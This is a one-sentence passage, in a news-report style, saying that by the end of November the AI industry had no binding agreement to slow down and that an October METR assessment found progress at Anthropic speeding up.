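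By the end of November the industry had no binding agreement to slow down, and METR had found in its October assessment that progress at Anthropic was speeding up.
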